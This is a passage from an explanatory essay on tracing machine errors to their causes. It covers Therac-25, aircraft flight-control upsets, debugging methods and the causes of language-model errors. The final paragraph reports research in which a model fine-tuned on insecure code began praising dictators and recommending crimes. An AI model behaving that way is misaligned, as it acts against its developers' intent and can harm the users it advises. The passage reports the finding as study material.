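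Mackie's definition presupposes that some complete set of conditions suffices for the event, which Anscombe refused to assume. If standard quantum mechanics is right, the uranium in the lid belongs to no such set on the day before a memory error. So the uranium isn't strictly an INUS condition of the error that day, even though the error comes from it. To count the uranium as a cause, Mackie's account would have to allow conditions that only give the effect some probability.

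Mackie thought it arbitrary to single out one condition in a sufficient set as the main cause. Still, the choice often depends on which cases are being compared. If the owner asks why the house burned tonight rather than last night, the answer is the short-circuit. If a neighbour had the same short-circuit but no fire, the answer may be the missing sprinkler. Mackie called the range of cases that a question covers its *causal field*.

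The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people pick out a voluntary human act or something abnormal as the cause of an event and treat the rest as background. People usually treat oxygen as a background condition of a fire, but they call it the cause if it leaks into a factory process that is supposed to exclude it. When flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the passers-by who also failed to water them, because watering was the gardener's job.

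Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), asked people about a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but one day both do. People were more willing to say that the red wire caused the short-circuit, although the two wires contributed equally. Hitchcock and Knobe suggested that this habit is useful because the abnormal condition is usually the one worth changing. Some psychologists think that such judgements are about blame. Because people don't blame wires, that explanation is less natural here, though it may explain some cases involving people.

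What a machine is *supposed* to do therefore determines whether there was an error at all, and it also helps people decide which condition to call the cause. An engineer who examined only the currents in the two wires would have no reason to pick the red one as the cause.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

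The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it used a much stronger electron beam, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. Without them, the strong beam was extremely dangerous.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She quickly changed it to "e" and continued. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the routine controlling the beam could miss a correction made during that time. Another routine registered the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons, so the machine combined that position with the beam strength for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

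The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. The operator was used to minor faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error, but it also had hardware interlocks, separate devices that stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe, so the error at worst blew fuses. AECL left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The first overdose in Tyler thus required at least three things together: a quick correction, a program that missed it and the absence of an interlock.

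The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 involved another programming error. During set-up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was 0. The counter had a maximum of 255, so every 256th pass returned it to 0. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

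In Mackie's terms, the Tyler and Yakima overdoses had two different sufficient sets of conditions, and the missing interlock belongs to both. Correcting the error behind the Tyler accident would not have protected the patient in Yakima, but a suitable interlock could have protected both patients. This is a good reason to add the interlock first, but the programming errors were just as necessary to the accidents they helped cause.

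AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random effects such as alpha particles and electrical noise.

### The dispute over root causes

Accident investigators often look for a *root cause*, the condition supposedly behind all the others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow illustrated why one can be hard to identify with the example of someone who misses a job interview. A cracked coffee pot makes him late, he locks his keys inside, the neighbour's car won't start, and all the taxis are taken because of a bus strike. Perrow attributed the missed interview to the way these failures interacted rather than to any one of them, and argued that such accidents are to be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

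Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety, went further in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems always contain several faults and that a disaster needs several of them to combine, so attributing it to a root cause is fundamentally wrong. He thought the practice reflects a social need to blame something specific. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), objected that a chain of events has no natural beginning. Inadequate testing lay behind the programming error in the Therac-25, and decisions about staff and money lay behind the inadequate testing. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and they may stop at whatever is familiar or easy to fix.

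The Therac-25 gives her a strong example. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but they suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. They changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

Engineers who defend root cause analysis can reply that somebody has to decide what to repair. Guidance from the US Department of Energy in 1992 defined the root cause as the one whose correction would prevent the same event and similar ones from recurring. The cause of Intel's memory errors fits this definition well. Rauch reports that the supplier's ceramics plant in Colorado was using water contaminated by waste from a uranium mine upstream. IBM later traced a burst of errors to a supplier's nitric acid, which was contaminated with polonium from a faulty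 device used to blow dust out of the bottles. In both cases, engineers knew what to clean up once they had found the source of contamination, even though nobody could have predicted which atom would flip which bit.

But even there, engineers could also redesign the memory cell so that it took more charge to flip, or add extra bits that let the computer detect and correct an error. If the root cause is whatever condition a repair should remove, one error may have several, and the best one to remove depends on cost and on who can make the change. The reply therefore justifies naming a cause for repair, but it doesn't provide the single exact cause that premise 2 needs. Someone who knew every instruction and every keystroke in the Tyler accident would still have to choose whether to call the typing, the code or the missing interlock the cause.

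## Tracing a malfunction to its cause

According to premise 2, investigators can identify the exact cause of a machine error. They have to find the conditions that produced the error before they can choose which one to call the cause. Programmers are good at finding these conditions when a program fails the same way every time, but if nobody can reproduce the failure, even a long, well-funded investigation may not find them.

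### Narrowing down by experiment

The computer scientist Andreas Zeller made perhaps the strongest case for premise 2. His *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) describes a failure as the end of a chain. A programmer writes a defect, some input makes the machine execute it, the program's state goes wrong, and the user eventually sees the result. Many defects never cause a failure, because their code doesn't run or a later step corrects the bad value. But Zeller holds that every failure can be traced to a wrong state, every wrong state to a defect, and every defect to the input that triggered it.

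Zeller is confident of this because a programmer can run a program again with one thing changed and see if it still fails. Historians can't run history again without the drugs to settle whether they caused the death of Elvis Presley, one of Zeller's examples. Zeller defines the actual cause as the smallest difference between the failing case and the most similar case that works. Electricity doesn't qualify, even though the program would not have failed without it, because a world without electricity is so different from ours.

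The programmer first reproduces the failure, then varies one thing at a time to narrow down the difference that causes it. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, automated this procedure and called it *delta debugging*. Suppose a program worked yesterday, but programmers have since made eight changes, each building on the earlier ones, and change 7 broke it. The first test applies changes 1 to 4, and the program works, so the fault came in later. The second applies 1 to 6, and the program still works. The third applies 1 to 7, and the program fails, so change 7 is the cause. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so three tests are enough for eight changes, and 14 would be enough for more than 8,000.

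Two changes may also be harmless separately and cause a failure together. Say the program fails only if it contains both change 3 and change 6, and that programmers can now apply the changes in any combination. Delta debugging then searches each half of the list while leaving the whole of the other half in place:

| Test | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | works | |
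| 2 | 5–8 | works | The failure needs something from each half |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | works | It needs 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | fails | It does not need 1 or 2 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | fails | Change 3 is one culprit |
| 6 | 1–4, 5 and 6 | fails | The other is 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | works | Change 6 is the other |

The result is exact, but it consists of two changes. Undoing either would repair the program, so somebody still has to choose which one to call the cause, as they had to choose among the typing, the code and the missing interlock in the Therac-25 accident at Tyler.

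Zeller's real test case was harder. A new release of GDB, a tool for examining running programs, no longer worked with his graphical front end. The old and new releases differed in 178,000 lines, which his software grouped into 8,721 changes. Trying them one by one would have taken 37 days. Since he had no record of their order, most of the early combinations did not produce a program he could test, and the search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping related changes cut this to 289 tests and 20 hours. Both searches ended at the same line, where someone had changed the word "arguments" in a message to "argument list", and Zeller's front end relied on the old wording. The method also works on inputs. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) reduced 95 user actions that crashed a browser to the three that caused the crash.

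The reworded message was certainly the cause of the GDB failure, but it's less clear that it was an error. The new wording was better English, and one could equally blame the front end for depending on the message's exact text. Zeller accepts this, arguing that experiments can establish a cause beyond doubt but that there are "no errors, only surprises" without a formal specification.

### Why a deterministic machine can be hard to trace backwards

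All of this depends on being able to repeat the run. "Without determinism, there is no way to prove causality," Zeller wrote. The programmer also needs the state and inputs that led to the failure, and the machine may no longer have them.

A deterministic machine has only one possible next state, but it may have many possible previous ones. For example, the inputs to an AND gate determine its output, but an output of 0 could come from inputs of 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. If the gate has eight inputs, 255 of the 256 possible combinations give 0. The past states of Turing's wheel are also ambiguous if nobody noted the position of the lever. A wheel now at position 2 may have moved there from position 1, or the lever may have held it at 2. Two clicks ago it could have been in any of its three positions.

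In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer called operations of this kind logically irreversible, and argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. His colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could avoid erasing anything by recording every step, and could then run backwards. Ordinary computers, however, constantly overwrite their memory. Zeller counted 42,991 variables in a single state of one compiler, and a run passes through millions or billions of states, so programmers log only the few things they expect to need. Many physicists believe that nature itself never loses information. If they are right, the erased bit still slightly affects the motion of the warm air around the computer, but no investigator will be able to recover it from there.

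### Bugs that disappear when someone looks

Jim Gray, who worked on fault-tolerant systems at Tandem Computers, distinguished two kinds of bug in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). A *Bohrbug*, which he named after Niels Bohr's solid-looking model of the atom, comes back whenever someone repeats the input. A *heisenbug*, named after Werner Heisenberg and his uncertainty principle, tends to disappear when someone looks for it.

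Timing causes many heisenbugs. Suppose two parts of a program each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 5. Each part reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other begins, the counter ends at 7. If both read it before either has written, both write 6, and one addition is lost. A difference of a few billionths of a second may determine which happens. A programmer who suspects a problem might add a command that prints the counter at every step, but printing takes time, and the delay may keep the two parts from overlapping.

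In the Tandem software Gray examined, a backup process retried the work whenever the first process failed. The retry failed for only one of 132 software faults. This is good evidence that the request alone did not reliably cause most of the faults, but they may still have been traceable. The Tyler error also depended on timing, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it at first. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it after the operator practised the correction until she could type it fast enough.

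Engineers can also record a run's inputs and their timing to replay the run exactly. But recording must have started before the failure, and replaying the software will not reproduce a bit flip in the hardware.

### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

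AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's service report, in which technicians quickly used flight-recorder data to trace the fault to one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). They replaced it, and the system passed its test. To find out what had gone wrong inside the computer, its manufacturer, Thales, examined the ELACs in France with NTSB investigators present.

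Airbus tried to answer this question by elimination. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes how Airbus worked through the possible scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a bit flip caused by a high-energy particle. On 28 November Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft, and the fix for most of them was to return to an older version of the software.

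An argument from elimination can miss the real cause, because investigators can only rule out causes they have thought of. Zeller's kind of proof was not available either, since no one can send the same particle through the same part of the chip again. The recall doesn't amount to an experiment. With only one upset, years of uneventful flying on the old software would prove little about what happened that day.

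Airbus had warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data, but space-weather researchers quickly disputed that the radiation was solar. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), scientists at the University of Surrey called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling", because the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude. SIDC also found no burst of solar protons under way, and thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Such rays arrive all the time, so a particle could have been involved even without a solar burst, but a burst would have provided independent evidence for one. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, said that nobody yet knew whether a particle had been involved.

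He also pointed out that new software could hardly affect how particles interact with a chip. Presumably the older version keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) suggests why the newer version might not have. Its author, Dewi Daniels, an engineer with nearly 45 years in safety-critical software, suspects that the newer version added a function whose results no other channel checked and did not keep spare copies of critical data. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team had stored every critical value three times, once with all its bits reversed. The program could then spot a corrupted copy, restore it from the others and add one to a permanent count of corruptions. A bit flip in that system leaves a record only because people designed the system to keep one.

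In May 2026, when Airbus had released nothing further, Daniels wrote, "We can therefore only guess at the cause." In late August, the record on NTSB Reports still described the investigation as ongoing and gave no probable cause. It lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

### Qantas 72

An earlier, much more violent malfunction took three years to investigate. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas 72 suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the inquiry and reported its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011). The findings have two parts, and one supports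 premise 2 far better than the other.

The first part explains why the flight computers put the aircraft into a dive. Three units sent them data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing can stall, so the computers respond to a high reading by pushing the nose down. Normally they averaged the readings from units 1 and 2, and compared all three units' readings as a check. If the reading from unit 1 or unit 2 differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. After that, they accepted the next readings as valid.

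Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to send false readings in short spikes. The computers filtered out almost all of them. But one spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended, so the computers accepted the second spike's angle of 50.6 degrees. They averaged this with the reading from unit 2, got 26 degrees, and commanded a steep descent. Airbus confirmed in simulations that spikes of the recorded size could produce the recorded movements.

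Investigators found a design flaw that had shown up only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and they could explain exactly how it worked. Airbus had introduced it in 1991 or 1992 while correcting a different problem from flight testing. But according to the ATSB, the information available nearly 20 years later made it difficult to determine exactly why none of the design reviews had caught the flaw.

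The spikes probably occurred because the processor in unit 1 attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but the investigators could not determine how this happened. The fault lasted until someone switched off the power. The investigators later vibrated the unit, put it through 15 hours of temperature cycles and exposed it to electromagnetic interference, but could not reproduce the fault.

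The same kind of fault had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, and two of those were in this unit, one of about 8,000. If such faults struck identical units at random, the chance that any two of three would hit the same unit is about 3 in 8,000, so something about this unit's hardware probably made it susceptible. The third event involved a unit whose processor module came from the adjacent batch, 42 places away in the build sequence. But nobody had recorded the details of individual components, so the investigators couldn't work out how many other units were as similar to this one.

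The ATSB considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference as possible triggers, and found each of them unlikely. The remaining possibility was a particle flipping a bit in memory. This was plausible because both affected units had been built a few months before the manufacturer introduced memory that could correct flipped bits, but the ATSB concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether a particle was involved.

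Later accounts have departed from this verdict, one making a particle seem a less likely cause and the other a more likely one. SIDC reports that the Australian investigators considered a particle "extremely unlikely", which is not what they wrote. Astronomy reports that radiation may have flipped a bit, but then treats the accident as an example of what such flips can do.

According to SIDC's account of the JetBlue case, Airbus, much like the Australians, was left with a particle as the last candidate. Airbus accepted that explanation, while the Australians left the question open. Airbus had thousands of aircraft in service and needed to act on the best explanation it had. That was a good reason for a recall, but it isn't evidence that a particle caused the fault. The Australian conclusion is more careful. It also did little harm to safety, because Airbus could redesign its algorithm to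 handle such spikes whatever their cause. But the unit's manufacturer could do little to prevent the fault without knowing the mechanism, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the fault instead.

### How common untraced faults are

Ordinary computers also fail in ways that nobody traces. In 2026 Gabriele Svelto, a Mozilla engineer, published figures for crashes of the Firefox browser. His software checks the memory address the program was trying to use when it crashed, to see whether a single flipped bit could explain it. Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports in one week, and the software flagged about 25,000 of them, or one in 19.

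Svelto considers the check conservative and thinks the true number is probably at least twice as high, which gives his estimate of up to 10 per cent. When he excludes crashes in which the computer had run out of memory or some other resource, the share rises to about 15 per cent. The doubling is his own judgement, but a memory test that some users run after a crash gives his method some independent support. The test lasts no more than three seconds and covers at most one gigabyte, and it has found one real hardware problem for every two crashes that he attributes to a bit flip.

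The percentages refer to crashes, and computers with bad memory chips crash more often than others, so the share of users with faulty hardware could be far below 10 per cent. Most of these faults seem to be permanently weak bits rather than particle strikes, and an engineer who had the computer could often find them. Mozilla's engineers have only the crash reports, which they deliberately designed so that nobody can link them to a particular user. Svelto adds that a flipped bit can cause a crash some time later, in a different part of the program, by which point its origin is lost. Another developer replied that his phone app's crash log was full of crashes that had happened exactly once, and that he doesn't investigate a crash in a new release until it has happened twice.

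Zeller listed "the CPU must be wrong" among the excuses that young programmers use to avoid responsibility. In 20 years he had found only four defects in a processor, a compiler or a programming language rather than in somebody's program. Suspecting the program first is sensible when a programmer can repeat the bug, but it is less reliable for a crash that happens once on a stranger's laptop.

Avionics workshops call this problem *no fault found*. A crew reports a malfunction, a technician removes the suspect unit, and the workshop can find nothing wrong with it. Estimates of how often this happens depend on the equipment and on who is counting, but they commonly range from a fifth to a half of the units removed. Sometimes a technician in a hurry has removed a working unit by mistake, and sometimes the unit has an intermittent fault that didn't appear during the workshop's tests. The unit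 from Qantas 72 had first produced data spikes in September 2006, and then worked for two years without a reported problem.

In data centres, a defective processor can give wrong answers without crashing or setting off any alarm. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, describes a case in which files were disappearing because a computer sometimes calculated their size as zero. The engineers eventually traced this to a single core of one processor. When it calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, the core gave 0 instead of 156, although it handled 1.1 to the power 52 correctly.

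The tracing worked because the core made the same mistake repeatedly. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they found a few such cores per several thousand machines. In 2023, researchers at Alibaba tested more than a million processors and found the problem in 3.61 out of every 10,000. Meta's engineers have reported a rate of about one device in a thousand. These figures cover only the faulty processors that someone detected, and no one knows how many wrong answers came from the undetected ones.

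### The reply that an unfound cause is still a cause

Someone who believes the everyday argument might reply that the spikes on Qantas 72 had a cause and the investigators were just unable to find it. Official practice supports this view. In June 1996 a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 pitched without a command while climbing out of Boston. NTSB Reports (1996) gives the probable cause as "an undetermined intermittent fault" in the system that moves the horizontal stabilizer. The investigators were sure that there had been a fault, and roughly where, but could not say what it was.

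The reply is right that a cause exists, and I think most engineers would agree. But accepting it means giving up premise 2, which was about finding the cause. People believe an undetermined fault has a cause because other faults have turned out to have causes and nothing they know about machines suggests an exception. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on a general view of the world rather than on tracing the fault.

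The same reply can be made about people. If the man who always orders tea asks for coffee one morning, and neither he nor anyone else can say why, his choice may still have had a cause. Someone who accepts this reply for the aircraft but rejects it for the man needs a reason other than the failed search, because the search failed in both cases.

Investigators could perhaps, in principle, find the cause of any machine error if they had a complete record of every voltage and every passing particle, setting aside any events that have no sufficient cause. But it would be unfair to compare such an ideal investigator with an ordinary waiter. The investigator should be compared with someone who has an equally complete record of the waiter's brain, body and surroundings, and nobody has shown that such a person would find no cause.

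Many software errors are still far easier to trace than human choices, because programmers can copy a program, restore its earlier state and run it a thousand times, and no one can do this with a customer in a café. These methods would not have helped with the spikes on Qantas 72, where investigators tested the actual unit and could not make it fail again.

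## Errors in systems that learn

Zeller's methods search for a defect that somebody wrote. The behaviour of a *learned system*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, depends mainly on numbers adjusted during training, so it can give a wrong answer even if every line of its code is correct. A complete record of a language model's wrong answer usually doesn't show why the answer was wrong, even though these models should be ideal cases for premise 2, because engineers can copy them, restart them and record every calculation.

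### How training sets the numbers

Suppose a program learns to predict taxi fares from past rides. It multiplies the distance by a rate, which starts at a guess of $1 per kilometre. The first ride covered 2 kilometres and cost $6, so the program's answer of $2 is $4 too low. The training procedure multiplies this shortfall by the distance and by 0.1, and adds the result, 0.8, to the rate. At the new rate of $1.80, the same ride comes to $3.60, which is closer. A second adjustment raises the rate to $2.28, and if every ride costs $3 per kilometre, the rate eventually settles at $3 without anyone having typed in that number.

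If half the rides come from a company that charges $4 per kilometre, the rate settles near $3.50 and the program gets every fare wrong. The multiplication and the adjustment both work, and all the fares in the record are accurate. The error comes from the mixture of rides, so nobody could find it by looking for a faulty instruction, though one could blame the designer for not including the company's name as an input.

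Training a language model is a much larger version of this procedure. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, to make that token more probable. Samuel's checkers program also learned its weights, but each one belonged to a factor he could name, such as mobility. A single weight in a language model usually has no such meaning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that its Claude models learn their own strategies during training, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

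Someone who asks why a model gave a wrong answer may therefore be asking about its arithmetic, its mechanism or its training. The *arithmetic* is the list of additions and multiplications that turned the prompt into the answer. An engineer who has the weights can record all of it, but this may explain very little. The taxi program's arithmetic for a 2-kilometre ride is 2 × 3.50 = 7, which doesn't show why the rate is 3.50. The *mechanism* is what groups of these calculations do, such as detecting that a name is famous. The *training* is the examples and adjustments that set the weights.

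### Asking the same question twice

Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) described a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

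The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which ranks first, and everything after that token may differ.

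Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines found that this was the main reason the order varied. Many engineers had thought it varied because the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Because of batching, one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 55, and further work reduced it to 42.

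The unmodified server was deterministic, since the same set of requests would always have produced the same answers. Barring hardware faults, the eight answers that gave "New York City" followed from the program, the weights and everything the server received. But a user sees only one of those requests, so no user could have worked out why the eight differed from the rest. They were not malfunctions, because Queens is in New York City. The fix provides the repeatability that Zeller's experiments need, but an engineer who can reproduce a false answer still has to explain it.

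### Three ordinary bugs at Anthropic

Some bad answers do come from faulty code in the software that runs a model. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs:

| Bug | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
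| Output corruption | A misconfiguration made very unsuitable tokens highly probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code |
| Compiler | A fast search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The bug in the compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. They later found that two steps calculated with different numbers of digits and could pick different tokens as the most probable. In late August they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the fast search.

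That bug behaved like one of Gray's heisenbugs. It changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its standard tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. A routine change on 29 August, meant to spread work among the servers, sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the engineers didn't immediately connect the change with the sudden rise in complaints.

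Premise 2 holds fairly well here. The engineers identified all three bugs within weeks of opening their investigation, although they never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the suspect code there as a precaution. They could also compare the faulty output with the better answers that the same weights gave on a server that worked properly. No such comparison is possible for an error in the weights themselves, because every correctly running copy of the model has it.

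### Tracing one wrong answer through a model

To explain errors of that kind, researchers have to look for the mechanism inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes, replaces parts of the model with more readable components trained to imitate them. The components in this *replacement model* are called *features*, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a famous name. A graph then shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to a particular answer.

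For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which supported the answer "Austin". A graph like this could be misleading, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This resembles one of Zeller's experiments, except that the researchers changed a pattern of activity rather than a line of code.

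Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a false answer about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name a paper he had written, the model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. In the researchers' account, a circuit in the model makes it refuse to answer by default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how features for familiar names inhibit this circuit, which lets the model answer questions about people like the basketball player Michael Jordan. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then gave a plausible title even though it lacked the facts to answer correctly.

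This explains the error much better than a list of multiplications would, but it doesn't identify a broken part. The features that suppressed the refusal for Karpathy also suppress it for Jordan, where the result is correct. An engineer could make them harder to activate, but the model might then refuse questions it can answer. The Karpathy error resembles the errors of Turing's inductive machine, which come from the same method as its correct conclusions.

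The method gave researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, according to a summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*. For the rest, they could see every calculation the model made but had no satisfactory account of the mechanism. The replacement model only approximates the original and may reach the same answer in a different way. Interventions can show that a feature matters, but they can't rule out other mechanisms that the graph missed.

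### Why training produces false statements

The mechanism behind a false answer shows how the model produced it, but not why training led to that mechanism. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some falsehoods are to be expected even when every training document is true. In their first example, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

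Their argument compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model produces is false, err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

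In the proof, each error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time. The model also wrongly rejects some true statements. If it is well calibrated, it gives the statements it rejects about the same total probability as the training distribution does. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two amounts of error gives the formula, and the 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half the test.

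A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5 per cent. If a perfectly calibrated model gets 10 per cent of the test wrong, at least 19 per cent of its answers about birthdays will be false.

A birthday also follows no pattern that a model could learn from other birthdays. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues expect a false-answer rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20 per cent, a model that has just finished its main training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on a method of Turing's that uses the number of things appearing only once in a sample to judge how much the sample has missed. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears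 so often in the training data.

Other errors come from how a model receives text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat false statements from their training data.

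Developers train models further to make them more truthful, but Kalai and colleagues think common grading methods work against this. Most of the major tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose stating a penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right, because at 90 per cent the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know".

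They don't claim that falsehoods are inevitable. A program could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know". But it would be badly calibrated and would do poorly at modelling language in general, which is the purpose of the main training.

The theorem also depends on how people define an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 version allows any set of outputs to count as errors, so somebody still has to specify which outputs those are.

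The theorem gives a minimum error rate but, like the formula for metastability, doesn't explain why the system gave a particular wrong date. The best available explanation may be that the fact was rare, training rewarded a good statistical fit and grading rewarded a guess, which is less than premise 2 requires.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also cause behaviour that looks nothing like the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) using 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model had normally given harmless answers, but afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

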